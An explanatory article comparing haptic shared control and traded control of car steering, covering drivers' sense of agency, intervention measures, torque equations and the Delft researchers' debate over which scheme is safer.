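# Haptic shared control and traded control in driving automation: sense of agency and safe intervention

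## Two ways to divide the steering between driver and automation

Many cars can now steer themselves while the driver supervises, and engineers can divide the steering between driver and automation in two ways. Under haptic shared control, both apply torque (turning force) to the steering wheel at the same time, so the driver feels the automation's torque and can oppose it. Under traded control, only one of them steers at a time, and control passes between them. Researchers compare the two schemes by how much drivers feel in control of the car and how well they correct the automation when it goes wrong.

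A car on lane centring, the feature that steers continuously to hold a car in its lane, can drift on a country road towards a motorcyclist its sensors have missed. No warning sounds, and the driver has to steer away to prevent a crash. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) created a similar case in a driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. Their 24 drivers wore a virtual-reality headset, held a wheel with force feedback and could not use the pedals. The car kept to 50 km/h and steered itself past slower traffic on a two-lane road. Once in every automated run, its programmed path crossed a motorcyclist's, and the car would hit him unless the driver intervened.

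With haptic shared control, a driver in that simulator had to resist the wheel as the automation turned it towards the motorcyclist. The automation kept applying torque, so the driver had to keep pushing against it for as long as the two were steering for different paths. If the driver eased off, the car moved back towards the automation's path.

Under traded control, by contrast, the automation's authority fell to zero once the driver's torque passed 0.2 newton metres, leaving the driver to steer alone. This takes only a light push, about one newton at the rim of a wheel 40 cm across, which is the weight of a 100-gram bar of chocolate. When the driver's torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second, the automation's torque built up again until the automation regained full authority or the driver intervened again. If the driver relaxed while the motorcyclist was still ahead,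 the car could head back to the faulty path.

George and colleagues kept both schemes simple to highlight the contrast between continuous correction and occasional intervention. They left out the warnings that a production car with traded control might give, and the automation never adapted its path to the driver.

### Same task, same time

The terms "shared control" and "traded control" come from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people work with computers to control remote undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. In their definition, a human and a computer share control when they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control when they work on it at different times. *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) applies the distinction to cars.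 A machine that shares control may extend what a person can do, as power steering does, or relieve the person of some of the work. A machine that trades control may replace the person or act as a back-up.

Read literally, the 1978 wording lets in a great deal, and the label spread to almost any arrangement in which imperfect automation needs a human. Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, therefore proposed a narrower definition. Human and robot share control when they are "interacting congruently in a perception-action cycle" on a dynamic task that either could perform alone under ideal circumstances. Each part of the definition excludes something:

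- "Congruently" means together and continuously, which rules out traded control, where the human leaves the loop and comes back later.
- The perception-action cycle rules out warnings and decision aids. A lane departure warning tells the driver something but does none of the steering.
- The requirement that either party could do the task alone rules out stability control and anti-lock brakes, which do things that no driver could do unaided.

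The definition also covers input mixing, in which a computer blends the driver's steering angle with its own and sends the result to the road wheels, which have no fixed mechanical link to the steering wheel. Abbink and colleagues point out that this gives the automation final control over the steering and, unless the designers add feedback, prevents the driver from feeling what the automation is doing. In haptic shared control, the steering wheel and road wheels stay coupled, and the driver can override the automation by applying enough force. This difference matters when the driver is expected to catch the automation's errors, which is why comparisons with traded control usually concern haptic shared control.

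Sharing and trading apply to individual tasks, so a driver can share one task with the automation and trade another at the same time. de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, give the example of a driver who has haptic guidance on the steering wheel and switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car in front. The driver then shares the steering but trades control of the speed. Speed control would also be shared if the cruise control were replaced by a pedal that pushes back against the driver's foot. A driver who steers while the automation works the pedals is not sharing control in this sense, because they are doing different tasks.

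Variants of traded control differ in what triggers the switch. The driver may press a button, or the car may hand back control when it reaches a certain place on the map or detects that the driver is distracted. In an emergency, the automation may take control without a request from the driver, as automatic emergency braking does. Marcano and colleagues judge that most advanced systems on the market use traded control. Basic haptic shared control is also on sale, in lane-keeping assistance that adds torque while the driver's hands are on the wheel.

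### Who must watch the road

Nearly all writing on the subject also uses a different classification, by level of automation. It comes from standard J3016 of the engineering society SAE, which sorts driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Levels 2 and 3 matter here. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and "must constantly supervise" (SAE, 2021), correcting the car whenever safety requires it. At Level 3 the automation does all of the driving under limited conditions, including watching the road, but "when the feature requests, you must drive" (SAE, 2021). The version of the SAE chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022) adds that a person using Level 2 features is driving even with both feet off the pedals and without steering.

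These roles follow from a system's design, and people do not always fill them. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a driver who uses adaptive cruise control and stops watching the road. That person still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one stretch of road and Level 0 on the next.

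The automation levels don't specify how the driver and the automation divide the steering. A Level 2 car can share it or trade it, and George and colleagues' simulated car did each in turn. Level 3 in practice means trading, since a driver who is free to look away cannot also be steering. Level 3 cars are still rare. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), BMW is discontinuing its Level 3 system in this year's revised 7 Series and Mercedes-Benz will probably drop its own, while hands-free Level 2 systems are becoming more common.

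The two levels also prepare the driver differently for a takeover, the passage of steering from automation to driver. At Level 3, a takeover normally starts with a takeover request, a signal from the car that the driver must resume control. The driver may have been reading and may need time to look up and make sense of the traffic, but knows that something is required. In a silent failure, such as the motorcyclist case, the automation makes an error that the car neither detects nor announces, so the driver has to notice the error and start any takeover without a prompt.

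Most research has studied takeovers that the automation requests. De Winter and colleagues cite one review that found 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from Level 3 automation and another that covered 189 studies of takeover warnings, whereas only a few articles had directly compared shared and traded control. In the cars most people drive, silent failures, which come without a warning, are the more pressing problem, and results on takeover requests cannot be assumed to apply to them.

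Drivers' reactions also depend on how much they expect a failure. George and colleagues told participants that the automation was still in development and might cause collisions. Every automated run lasted under two minutes and contained a failure, whereas few owners of Level 2 cars encounter errors nearly that often. The simulator drivers were primed to intervene, so they probably reacted better than ordinary drivers would.

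### Feeling in control and being able to intervene

The sense of agency is the experience of causing an action and its effects. Wen, Kuroki and Asama (2019), in *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, distinguish the feeling of moving one's own body, which healthy people seldom lose, from the feeling of controlling outside events, and only the second is relevant in a car. When automation is also steering, the car rarely moves exactly as the driver would predict from their own movements. Wen and colleagues suggest that the sense of agency then depends on a coarser match between what the car does and what the driver meant it to do.

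Perceived control, a closely related concept, is a driver's rating of how much control he or she had. George and colleagues had drivers rate the statement "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10 after every run. They measured responsibility and trust with separate statements. They based the control and responsibility statements on meaningful human control, a normative standard under which an automated system should respond to relevant human reasons and a human should remain answerable for it.

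The four are worth distinguishing. A driver may rate their control as sufficient because the wheel yields to a light push, even though the automation has produced nearly all of the car's path and the driver has had little sense of causing it. At Level 2, the driver remains legally responsible, whatever they feel. Distrust can even make drivers feel more responsible, as some participants in George and colleagues' study reported.

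None of these ratings measures whether the driver could have prevented a crash. If the sense of agency depends on a match between intention and outcome, a driver can feel it while contributing almost nothing, as long as the automation does what the driver wants. Wen and colleagues describe an experiment in which people felt some agency over another person's movements merely because they had heard the instructions for those movements first. A driver can also feel a loss of control while correcting the automation. Participants in the Delft simulator said that steering forces against their intention made them feel that control was being taken from them, and a driver correcting a shared wheel encounters those same forces.

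The ability to intervene depends on other things: seeing the hazard, understanding that the car will not deal with it, and having the time and strength to turn the wheel. The second is easy to overlook. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers, in which people supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes before the car ahead pulled out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of 76 drivers (28%) still crashed while looking straight at the object, because they expected the car to deal with it. Explicit instruction about the system's limits did not prevent these crashes.

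George and colleagues predicted that drivers who reacted faster to the failure would report more control, but those who reacted more slowly did. One correlation among 24 people aged 23 to 36, all from a university community, cannot establish a general rule. Still, the result makes it unsafe to use drivers' ratings of control as a measure of their ability to act.

The sense of agency may still affect safety indirectly. Wen and colleagues argue that drivers who lose it may disengage from driving and rely too heavily on the system, treating a Level 2 car as if it were Level 3. If they are right, the sense of agency helps keep drivers ready to intervene. Testing this requires measuring drivers' interventions separately from their sense of agency.

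### How experiments measure an intervention

A safe intervention is a correction early enough and large enough to keep the car on the road and avoid a collision. Experimenters usually judge an intervention's safety by reaction time, time to collision, peak steering torque, lane deviation and the number of collisions.

Reaction time runs from the start of the automation's error, or from the takeover request in studies of announced takeovers, to the driver's first response. George and colleagues started the clock when the automation's torque began to change faster than 0.18 newton metres per second. They stopped it when driver and automation first applied opposing torques under shared control, and when the driver's push took authority away from the automation under traded control. Because these end points differ slightly, a small difference in reaction time between the schemes would mean little.

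Their count of takeovers has a similar problem. Under traded control it counts transfers of steering, but under shared control, where no transfer occurs, it counts each time the driver's torque and the automation's begin to oppose each other. A higher count under shared control therefore means that the driver and the automation disagreed more often. It cannot by itself show that drivers rescued the car more often.

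Time to collision is the time left before impact if both road users keep their present motion. Researchers commonly use its lowest value during the event, which reflects both how soon the driver responded and how well the steering worked. Peak steering torque, the largest torque the driver applies, measures effort. A high peak can come from a late, violent swerve or from automation that holds the wheel stiffly, so researchers cannot identify the cause from peak torque alone.

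Lane deviation measures how far the car strays from the middle of its lane or another reference path. Large values normally suggest poor steering or an overcorrection. George and colleagues, however, measured deviation from the automation's programmed path, which led into the motorcyclist during the failure, so a large deviation at that point could mean that the driver had avoided a collision.

Collisions are the simplest measure but often the least informative, because nearly everyone in a small experiment may avoid the crash under both schemes. Even then, time to collision can distinguish a comfortable margin from a near miss.

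## How each scheme acts on the steering wheel

A driver feels the automation through the steering wheel, where the automation's torque combines with torque from the driver's hands and the tyres. The same equation of motion describes the wheel under both shared and traded control. The schemes differ in what happens to the automation's torque when the driver pushes against it.

### The torques on the wheel

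Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, worked out this equation for a driving simulator with a motorised steering wheel. With simpler symbols than theirs, it reads:

J·α + b·ω = D + A + R

On the left, J is the moment of inertia of the wheel and everything that turns with it, α is the wheel's angular acceleration, b is its damping (a resistance that grows with speed) and ω is its angular speed. The torques on the right come from the driver (D), the automation (A) and the road (R), and are positive when they turn the wheel to the left. A wheel at rest stays at rest unless the three torques don't cancel out, in which case its inertia and damping determine how quickly it starts to turn.

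The road torque comes from the tyres. When the front wheels are turned, their contact with the road pulls them back towards straight ahead, which is why a steering wheel spins back if the driver lets go after a corner. Griffiths and Gillespie modelled this self-aligning torque as a spring whose pull is proportional to the steering angle. The torque generally also depends on speed, but their simulated car always drove at 7 metres per second.

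Scholtens, Barendswaard and colleagues (2018), in *A new haptic shared controller reducing steering conflicts*, set the stiffness of their simulator's wheel to 4.2 newton metres per radian, or about 0.07 newton metres per degree. Holding that wheel 10 degrees from the centre takes roughly 0.7 newton metres, even with no automation.

Rearranging the equation shows what the driver feels:

D = J·α + b·ω − A − R

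The driver senses D through the stretching of the skin and soft tissue of the fingers. A driver who knows how the wheel normally feels at a given angle can, in effect, subtract that feel and attribute the rest to the automation. The accuracy of this judgment depends on how well the driver predicts R. For example, a slippery road weakens the self-aligning torque, and a driver could mistake that change for something the automation did.

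### Automation that the driver can overpower

An engineer could program the motor to hold the wheel at the automation's chosen angle whatever the driver did. The driver would then feel a locked wheel. Griffiths and Gillespie instead gave the automation a finite impedance, meaning a limited resistance to being pushed off its target. They made its torque proportional to the gap between the target angle θₐ and the wheel's actual angle θ:

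A = K·(θₐ − θ)

The gain K is a stiffness. If it is zero, the driver gets no guidance, and if it is extremely large, the driver cannot move the wheel away from the target. At moderate values, the automation behaves like a spring that the driver can feel and can stretch with enough force. Griffiths and Gillespie compare the sensation to driving with the front tyres in a rut, where the car follows the rut by itself but the driver can steer out of it.

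Their automation found its target angle by aiming at a point on the centre line a fixed distance ahead and correcting for the road's curvature. They chose this method because it resembles how people steer, so a driver who also wanted to follow the centre line would meet little resistance.

Griffiths and Gillespie placed 30 cylinders along the centre line and gave the automation no information about them, so that drivers would have to override it. The 11 participants had to steer around the cylinders against the automation's torque, on a course that took just under five minutes. The assistance still improved lane keeping by at least 30%, so torque that drivers can overpower can still help them. Each override requires extra force. Griffiths and Gillespie kept the torque low enough that they considered this effort small, but they did not measure it.

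A driver's arms also act like a spring. Izadi and Ghasemi (2020), in *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms*, model driver and automation in the same way, each with a target angle, a stiffness and a damping. If the wheel is at rest and the road torque is small enough to ignore, their equations reduce to a weighted average:

θ = (K_d·θ_d + K·θₐ) / (K_d + K)

Here θ_d is the driver's target angle and K_d is the stiffness of the driver's arms. If the driver and the automation are equally stiff, the wheel settles halfway between their targets. If the driver is three times as stiff, it settles three quarters of the way from the automation's target to the driver's. Drivers can raise their stiffness by gripping harder, using both hands or tensing opposing muscles, so they can change their share of control authority from moment to moment.

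The motor must also be back-drivable, meaning the driver can turn it by pushing on the wheel. Izadi and Ghasemi recommend a motor with low inertia and a low mechanical advantage between motor and steering column. Otherwise the driver would have to overcome the motor's own resistance as well as the programmed spring.

They propose letting the automation vary its stiffness and damping while the car is moving. It would soften when the driver should have more control and stiffen when the driver's steering is not enough to avoid an obstacle. They tested this only in numerical simulations with a modelled driver, where both the driver and the automation had detected the obstacle. A silent failure would be harder to handle, because automation that has missed a motorcyclist has no information showing that the driver's swerve is correct. A rule that stiffens the wheel against apparent driver errors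 could then make it harder for the driver to avoid the motorcyclist.

### Four design choices

With a single stiffness, designers have only one way to adjust the guidance. A more recent structure, the Four Design Choices Architecture, separates decisions that earlier designs had combined. It comes from van Paassen, Boink and colleagues (2017), in *Four design choices for haptic shared control*, and George and colleagues built both of their steering schemes on it. Its parts are a reference path, a feedback torque, a feedforward torque and a stiffness. The torques that Scholtens and colleagues used, together with a spring for the stiffness, give:

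A = F·(p·y + h·ψ) + L·δ + K·(θₐ − θ)

The reference path determines y, ψ, δ and θₐ. In this architecture, the reference should be human-compatible, meaning a path that a person might drive. People often cut bends or move across the lane before entering them, so automation that sticks to the centre line will push against drivers who are steering well. Scholtens and colleagues had 16 people drive the course without assistance and fitted a model of driver steering to their average path. The fit was typically off by 4 cm in right-hand bends and 17 cm in left-hand ones. *Haptic steering support* (Huijsing, 2022) used a driver model that cut bends moderately. George and colleagues' car followed a recorded path by steering towards a point further along it.

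F scales the haptic feedback, a torque that corrects errors after they have arisen. The car's sideways distance from the reference path is y, its heading error is ψ, and p and h set how much each error counts. Scholtens and colleagues used values of 1.5 for F, 0.05 newtons for p and 0.03 newton metres per degree for h. With these values, a car half a metre off the path and pointing 2 degrees away from it would produce a gentle torque of about 0.13 newton metres.

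The level of haptic support, L, scales the feedforward torque, which otherwise depends only on δ, the steering angle that the reference path requires at that point. The torque therefore helps turn the car into a bend even when the car is exactly on the path. Scholtens and colleagues compare feedback to a teacher who corrects every small deviation and feedforward to one who shows the way. *Acceptance of Haptic Shared Control Design Choices for Car Steering* (Huijsing, Pool and colleagues, 2026) identifies feedforward as a main contributor to how well driver and automation steer together.

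K is the level of haptic authority, the stiffness with which the automation holds the wheel at its target angle. Zwaan, Petermeijer and Abbink (2019), in *Haptic shared steering control with an adaptive level of authority*, describe it as a virtual spring around that angle. Other implementations instead multiply the wheel's ordinary stiffness by a factor. Scholtens and colleagues left this factor at 1, which gave the automation practically no added authority.

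Feedback and authority both resist a driver who leaves the automation's reference path, but they act at different times. If the car is exactly on the path when the driver swerves, the authority spring resists as soon as the wheel turns. The feedback torque depends on the car's position and heading, so it starts at zero and builds up as the car moves away. A stiff spring therefore makes it harder to begin an evasive manoeuvre, and strong feedback makes it harder to stay off the path afterwards.

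Older designs did not let engineers adjust these effects separately. The controller that Scholtens and colleagues used for comparison predicted where the car would be in 0.7 seconds if the driver kept the wheel still. It then converted the distance between that position and the road's centre line into a single torque. Changing the path also changed the strength of the guidance, and the controller had no feedforward to help before a predicted error appeared. The newer design produced fewer conflicts in their simulator.

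According to Zwaan and colleagues, stiffer guidance generally keeps the car further from the lane edges, but it also produces larger opposing torques when driver and automation disagree. Drivers usually accept any good enough position in the lane rather than follow one exact line, so stiff guidance can correct harmless deviations. Zwaan and colleagues therefore designed guidance that stiffens only when the car is about to cross a lane marking.

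### Switching at a torque threshold

Traded control can use the same automation torque with a switch in front of it. In the equation of motion, A becomes m·A, where m is the automation's authority and lies between 0 and 1:

J·α + b·ω = D + m·A + R

Under haptic shared control, m stays at 1. In George and colleagues' version of traded control, m changes with the driver's torque, and their 0.2 newton metre rule works as a three-state machine.

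| State | Automation's authority (m) | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Automation steers | 1 | Driver's torque rises above 0.2 newton metres: driver steers |
| Driver steers | 0 | Driver's torque stays below 0.2 newton metres for more than one second: automation returns |
| Automation returns | Rises gradually from 0 | Authority reaches 1: automation steers. Driver's torque rises above 0.2 newton metres: driver steers |

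When a driver steers left and then right, the driver's torque on the wheel passes through zero. The one-second delay prevents the automation from starting to come back at that point, in the middle of the manoeuvre.

The switch responds to the driver's torque, which is an imperfect sign of what the driver wants. As George and colleagues describe the rule, it depends on the size of the torque and not its direction, so a driver who pushes firmly to help the automation round a bend could switch it off. The opposite error is also possible. A driver who is happy with the car's course on a straight road needs hardly any torque to keep it there, and after a second the switch responds as if the driver had stopped steering.

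Below the threshold, the driver's torque still reaches a mechanically coupled wheel, so traded control includes a small amount of sharing, up to 0.2 newton metres.

*Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving* proposes a scheme in which the driver can intervene while the automation remains active. This avoids the abrupt loss of the automation's torque, but the driver may again have to steer against that torque.

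### Measuring steering conflict

Steering conflict means that driver and automation apply torque in opposite directions. George and colleagues calculated it by multiplying the two torques and reversing the sign:

C = −D·A, when D and A have opposite signs and both are larger than 0.2 newton metres

In all other cases C is zero. The threshold stops slight pressure on the wheel from counting as disagreement. C is a product of two torques, so its unit is the newton metre squared, and doubling both torques quadruples C.

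Scholtens and colleagues used a simpler measure, which recorded only whether the torques had opposite signs and which way the driver was pushing. It gives the share of time the torques were opposed, counting a light push the same as a hard one. Results from the two measures are therefore not interchangeable, since a design change could shorten the time spent in conflict while making the remaining conflicts more forceful.

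George and colleagues averaged C over each run, so a hard struggle of 1.5 newton metres on each side for 2 seconds would give the same average as mild opposition of 0.5 newton metres on each side for 18 seconds. Drivers might experience the two very differently, and only the first resembles an emergency.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A car is travelling along a straight road, and the automation holds the steering wheel at 0 degrees with a stiffness of 0.15 newton metres per degree. The driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees left to avoid an obstacle. At first, the calculation leaves out the pull of the tyres.

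With haptic shared control, the driver has to hold 10 × 0.15 = 1.5 newton metres, which is 7.5 newtons at the rim of a wheel 40 cm across, roughly the force needed to lift 750 grams. The automation applies the same torque in the opposite direction, so the conflict value is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 newton metres squared. The torque and the conflict value stay the same for as long as the driver and the automation steer toward different angles.

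With traded control, the driver reaches the 0.2 newton metre threshold after turning the wheel 0.2 ÷ 0.15 = 1.3 degrees. The automation's authority then falls to zero, and the driver turns the remaining 8.7 degrees without opposition. If the cut is immediate, the conflict value never rises above about 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. But George and colleagues found no reliable difference in average conflict between the schemes in their experiment, which suggests that real interventions did not follow this calculation closely.

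If the wheel has the same stiffness as the one in Scholtens and colleagues' simulator, holding it at 10 degrees against the tyres takes another 0.7 newton metres. The driver then needs about 2.2 newton metres under shared control and 0.7 under traded control. The conflict value under shared control rises to about 3.3 because the driver's torque now includes this extra effort, although the disagreement is still 10 degrees.

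In a bend, the same effect can hide a disagreement between the driver and the automation. Suppose the automation, using only the spring, aims for 20 degrees and the driver holds the wheel at 15. The tyres pull back with about 1.1 newton metres and the automation supplies 0.75, so the driver has to add 0.35 in the same direction as the automation. The conflict value is zero even though the two are aiming for different paths, so a low value does not prove that the automation was doing what the driver wanted.

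### What disagreement costs the driver

Under haptic shared control, the effort a driver must sustain to resist the automation grows with the size of their disagreement and the automation's stiffness. Halving the stiffness in the example would halve the opposing torque to 0.75 newton metres, but would also weaken the guidance when the automation was right. The benefit of the opposing torque is that the driver can feel throughout which way the wheel will turn if they relax.

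Traded control spares the driver this effort but changes the feel of the wheel abruptly. With the tyres included, the driver in the example reaches the threshold at about 0.9 degrees, where the push of 0.2 newton metres balances the combined torque of the automation and the tyres. Once the automation's torque disappears, the same push turns the wheel to 2.7 degrees, three times the previous angle, unless the driver eases off. The wheel's inertia and damping would spread this movement over about a second. A driver who pushed harder in an emergency would cause a larger movement and might have to correct it.

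The automation may also resume control before the driver wants it to. On this wheel, holding any angle smaller than 2.7 degrees takes less than 0.2 newton metres of torque. When a driver swerves and then straightens the wheel, the driver's torque drops below the threshold and the one-second count begins, even if the driver is still steering attentively.

In George and colleagues' simulator, the car was only 10 km/h faster than the vehicles it overtook, so it gained only 2.8 metres on them in a second. A driver who moved out around the motorcyclist and then held the wheel lightly could still be beside him when the automation began to steer again. Overriding it a second time would take no more force than before, but the driver would first have to notice that it had resumed steering.

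### When the steering wheel is decoupled

A steer-by-wire car has no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, so designers can use input mixing, which combines angles instead of torques. Marcano and colleagues write it as:

u = λ·uₐ + (1 − λ)·u_d

Here u is the steering command sent to the road wheels, uₐ is the automation's command, u_d is the driver's command, and λ is the automation's share, between 0 and 1. If the driver commands 10 degrees, the automation commands 0 and λ is 0.5, the road wheels receive a command of 5 degrees. To get 10, the driver would have to turn the steering wheel to 20. If λ is 1, turning the steering wheel has no effect.

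In a silent failure, pushing harder would therefore help the driver only by turning the wheel further. Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011) note in *Haptic shared control* that design guidelines commonly recommend that the human interact continuously with the automation and keep final authority. Coupled steering meets both conditions if the driver can overpower the automation, but input mixing alone guarantees neither.

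A steer-by-wire car does not have to use input mixing, though. Griffiths and Gillespie point out that it needs a motor on the steering wheel anyway, to imitate the feel of the road, and that the same motor could convey the automation's torque. Software could then make the decoupled wheel behave like a coupled one by simulating a spring that the driver can feel and overpower.

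## The theoretical case for sharing and the case for trading

Which scheme is safer depends both on the torques on the wheel and on how drivers behave after long stretches in which nothing goes wrong. Abbink and de Winter, both of Delft University of Technology, debated the question in front of students over ten years. De Winter and colleagues published the debate in 2022, with Abbink arguing for haptic shared control, de Winter for traded control and Petermeijer for a compromise, each under his own name.

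### Six pitfalls of automation

The debaters start from the same list of problems, which de Winter compiled from research on aviation, industry and driving. Most of that research concerned traded control.

- Loss of situation awareness or mode awareness: the supervising driver misses something on the road, or does not know which functions are switched on and acts as if the car were in a different mode.
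- Deskilling: manual skill fades without practice.
- Unbalanced workload: the driver has almost nothing to do until the automation fails, and then has too much to do at once.
- Behavioural adaptation: people use up the safety margin that a new device gives them. When ships acquired radar in the mid-twentieth century, their crews sailed faster.
- Misuse: the driver relies on the automation more than its reliability justifies.
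- Disuse: the driver leaves useful automation switched off, often because of false alarms or annoyance.

The evidence for these problems is uneven. For deskilling, de Winter calls the experimental evidence scarce. In one flight-simulator study, short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often, but the two groups flew different aircraft. In a 1958 laboratory experiment, people who returned to a tracking task after a year or two did worse for about 15 minutes and then recovered. This suggests that the skill itself lasts, but a driver in an emergency would not have 15 minutes to recover it. Automation can even improve situation awareness if drivers are motivated to keep watching, probably because not having to steer frees their attention.

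### Abbink's case for sharing

Abbink's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Cars will need a driver's corrections for a long time to come.
2. Traded control produces the six pitfalls, and they are more dangerous in a car than in an aircraft.
3. A driver who continuously feels the automation's torque avoids most of them.
4. Therefore, as long as drivers are responsible for the automation's failures, they should share the steering with it.

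Abbink accepts that traded control is the best solution once the automation is reliable enough for manufacturers to take responsibility while it is active. He objects to cars that steer themselves but still rely on the driver to intervene when the automation fails.

On the second premise, Abbink points out that airlines select their pilots, train them extensively and put two in each cockpit, and that pilots usually have far more time to react than drivers. De Winter replies that airlines automated flying out of necessity and to save fuel, and that automating driving could bring greater benefits because driving kills so many people. This may be true, but it doesn't answer the point about time, because a driver with two seconds to correct an error is still in a worse position than a pilot with two minutes.

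Abbink goes too far, though, when he blames the pitfalls on traded control rather than on automation itself. Anti-lock brakes never take over the steering, yet one study found that taxis with them followed other cars more closely than taxis without them. He concedes that behavioural adaptation also occurs under shared control but argues that designers can anticipate and prevent it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. In Abbink's account, drivers learn through their hands where the automation steers well and where it steers poorly, so they come to trust it about as much as its performance warrants. They keep their skills because they never stop steering. When they disagree with the automation, they can correct it without switching it off, and it can use the corrections to adjust its reference path. Drivers can also use the quick reflexes that people use in walking and cycling.

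Petermeijer finds this plausible but says there is little evidence for it. A driver could have both hands on the wheel and still be thinking about something else. The track experiments in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* partly support his doubt, since drivers crashed with their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the obstacle. But those drivers were supervising automation that steered for them, so the experiments do not show that people who share the steering would do the same. Abbink's evidence also has gaps. He cites a simulator experiment in which drivers with haptic guidance kept to their lane better than drivers without it or the same guidance with nobody holding the wheel, but the experiment did not include traded control. For failures, he relies on a study in which drivers who shared the steering stayed on the road when the automation failed just before a curve.

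### The horse metaphor

Abbink compares haptic shared control to riding a horse. *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction* (Flemisch, Adams et al., 2003) introduced the comparison by contrasting a cyclist with a policeman on horseback. The cyclist is late for an appointment and crossing a crowded park, and he must stop whenever he needs to look at his map. The policeman can attend to other things as he rides, because the horse avoids trees and people by itself and he can feel what it is doing through the reins and his seat. A rider can loosen the reins to give the horse more freedom to choose its path, or tighten them to control it more directly. In a vehicle, an active joystick could replace the reins, and the driver could take more control by gripping it more tightly.

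De Winter objects that horse riding is difficult and may be the most dangerous recreation. Flemisch and colleagues had themselves warned that horses require vigilance and that riders need substantial training. Most drivers would get no such training, so they may not find a shared wheel as natural as Abbink hopes.

A bigger problem with the horse comparison is that the rider can look at a map because the horse has seen the trees, whereas a Level 2 driver has to watch the road because the automation may have missed something. In a silent failure, the automation has not detected the hazard and keeps steering as usual, so the driver feels nothing wrong through the wheel. Haptic shared control helps a driver who is watching the road and knows that the automation is going the wrong way, which is a narrower benefit than the comparison suggests.

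### Small gains and higher speeds

De Winter argues that haptic guidance offers negligible benefits over manual driving. One of his examples is an experiment he ran with Abbink. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?* (Melman, de Winter and Abbink, 2017), 24 people drove a simulated car along 13.9 km of curved road. The car was 1.8 metres wide and cones marked a 2.2-metre lane, which left 20 cm on each side. Drivers were on average 8.7 cm from the centre of the lane without guidance and 7.4 cm with continuous guidance, an improvement of 1.3 cm.

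The average understates the gain from continuous guidance. The share of time that drivers spent outside the cones fell from 7.21% to 3.40%, and their workload ratings fell from 48% to 33% of the scale. Leaving the lane matters more for safety than a centimetre's difference in position within it. In another experiment that de Winter cites, which used a wider road, guidance reduced the average distance from the centre from 0.23 metres to 0.14 or 0.16, depending on the type of guidance.

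Abbink argues that haptic guidance gives drivers a small benefit in routine driving so that they stay involved and can catch errors, and that better lane keeping was never its main purpose. De Winter replies that automation keeps a car centred better than people do, so anyone who wanted accurate lane keeping would leave the driver out. Both points can be true, and together they make routine lane keeping a poor test of shared and traded control.

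De Winter's evidence that guidance makes people drive faster comes from the same experiment. Average speed rose from 105.7 km/h without guidance to 113.3 km/h with continuous guidance. At the higher speed, a car travels another 2.1 metres in every second the driver takes to react, and it carries about 15% more kinetic energy into a crash. Melman and colleagues put a sharp bend near the end of the route to show the possible consequences of speeding. The two largest errors there, 1.4 and 0.6 metres from the lane centre, came from drivers with continuous guidance who had entered the bend at 135 and 117 km/h. Across all 24 drivers, though, lane keeping in the bend did not differ reliably between conditions.

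A small change in the design removed most of the extra speed. In one version, the guidance faded out between 125 and 130 km/h, and drivers averaged 106.4 km/h. Fourteen of the 24 never drove fast enough to feel it fade, so knowing that they would lose the guidance was apparently enough to keep their speed down. A second version gave guidance only when the car was about to stray more than 20 cm from the centre. Drivers averaged 108.3 km/h with this version, which was not reliably different from their speed in manual driving.

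This supports Abbink's claim that designers can deal with behavioural adaptation. De Winter answers that a car could simply prevent speeding with intelligent speed adaptation, which limits engine power. But a speed limiter works equally well with either steering scheme, so it gives no reason to prefer trading. The experiment also doesn't show that sharing makes people speed more than trading would, because nobody in it drove with traded control. De Winter's own survey of the pitfalls cites a study in which drivers went faster with adaptive cruise control, a form of traded control.

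### Conflicts and hidden modes

Abbink has more difficulty answering the objection about lane changes. If the automation plans to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane, or the other way round, haptic shared control produces a steering conflict. Software can try to infer what the driver wants, but de Winter argues that its predictions will never be perfect, so some conflicts are inevitable. Annoyed drivers may switch the system off and lose all its benefits. He adds that in a survey of cars on sale, drivers trusted lane-keeping systems less than adaptive cruise control.

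Abbink expects the automation to learn from the driver's corrections. This should help with recurring disagreements, such as when a driver habitually cuts a certain kind of bend. It helps less when the driver rejects a single lane change because of something the automation has not seen.

Petermeijer observes that traded control also has nuisances. If the automation passes too close to a parked car, a driver who corrects it switches it off and has to steer alone. When Petermeijer and his colleagues compared shared and traded control in this situation on a test track, drivers preferred shared control. Both schemes can therefore annoy drivers, and long-term studies are needed to find out which annoyance leads more people to stop using the system.

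De Winter also doubts that drivers can always feel whether the automation is on, because the torque may be too small to notice when the car is following its target path or the driver is holding the wheel loosely. He is right about straight roads, where a car exactly on its path gets no guidance torque, so the wheel feels the same as if the system had switched itself off. The guidance torque in Melman and colleagues' experiment averaged only 0.21 newton metres, about the same as the light push that made the traded automation yield in George and colleagues' simulator. De Winter notes that Volvo's Pilot Assist, which guides the wheel haptically, needs status lights and hands-on-wheel warnings.

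His objection is stronger for some failures than for others. A driver can feel the torque when automation steers towards a motorcyclist, but if it stops working on a straight road, the driver may feel no change until the next bend, when the expected steering help is missing. Shared control therefore needs a display for the second kind of failure. Traded control needs one too, because a driver with both hands off the wheel can't feel either failure.

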